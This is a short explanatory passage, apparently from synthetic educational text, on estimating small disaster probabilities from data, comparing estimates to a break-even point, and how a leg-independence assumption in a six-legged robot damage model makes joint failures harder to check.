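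Estimating a small probability from data takes about as many disasters as sampling does. With n disasters, the typical error is about 1/√n of the true probability, so 25 disasters give an error of about 20% and 100 give about 10%. If disasters happen once in 1,000 tries, collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 tries. If the agent has to make those tries on real jobs, averaging only means that the disasters happen during data collection instead of training. Averaging reduces the number of real disasters when the probabilities come from existing records, component tests or expert knowledge, or when many agents can use the same estimate.

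The estimate only needs to show whether the job's disaster probability is above or below the break-even point. With a loss of 5,000, the break-even point is 1 in 5,000. Three disasters in 3,000 recorded tries are good evidence that the probability is too high, because the chance of seeing three or more at break-even would be about 2%. With a loss of 500, the break-even point is 1 in 500. Six disasters in 6,000 tries would be slightly weaker evidence that the probability is low enough, because the chance of seeing six or fewer at break-even would be about 5%. The second decision needs more data because the true probability is closer to the break-even point.

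Assumptions can make a large model easy to build but harder to check. For the six-legged robot, Paul and colleagues needed only two probabilities to cover all 81 combinations of damage, because they assumed that each leg fails independently. If one fall often broke two legs, the model would underestimate how often legs fail together. Under their assumptions, a particular leg is missing 1 time in 20, but a particular pair is missing only 1 time in 400. Checking whether legs fail together therefore takes many more records than estimating how often one leg fails.
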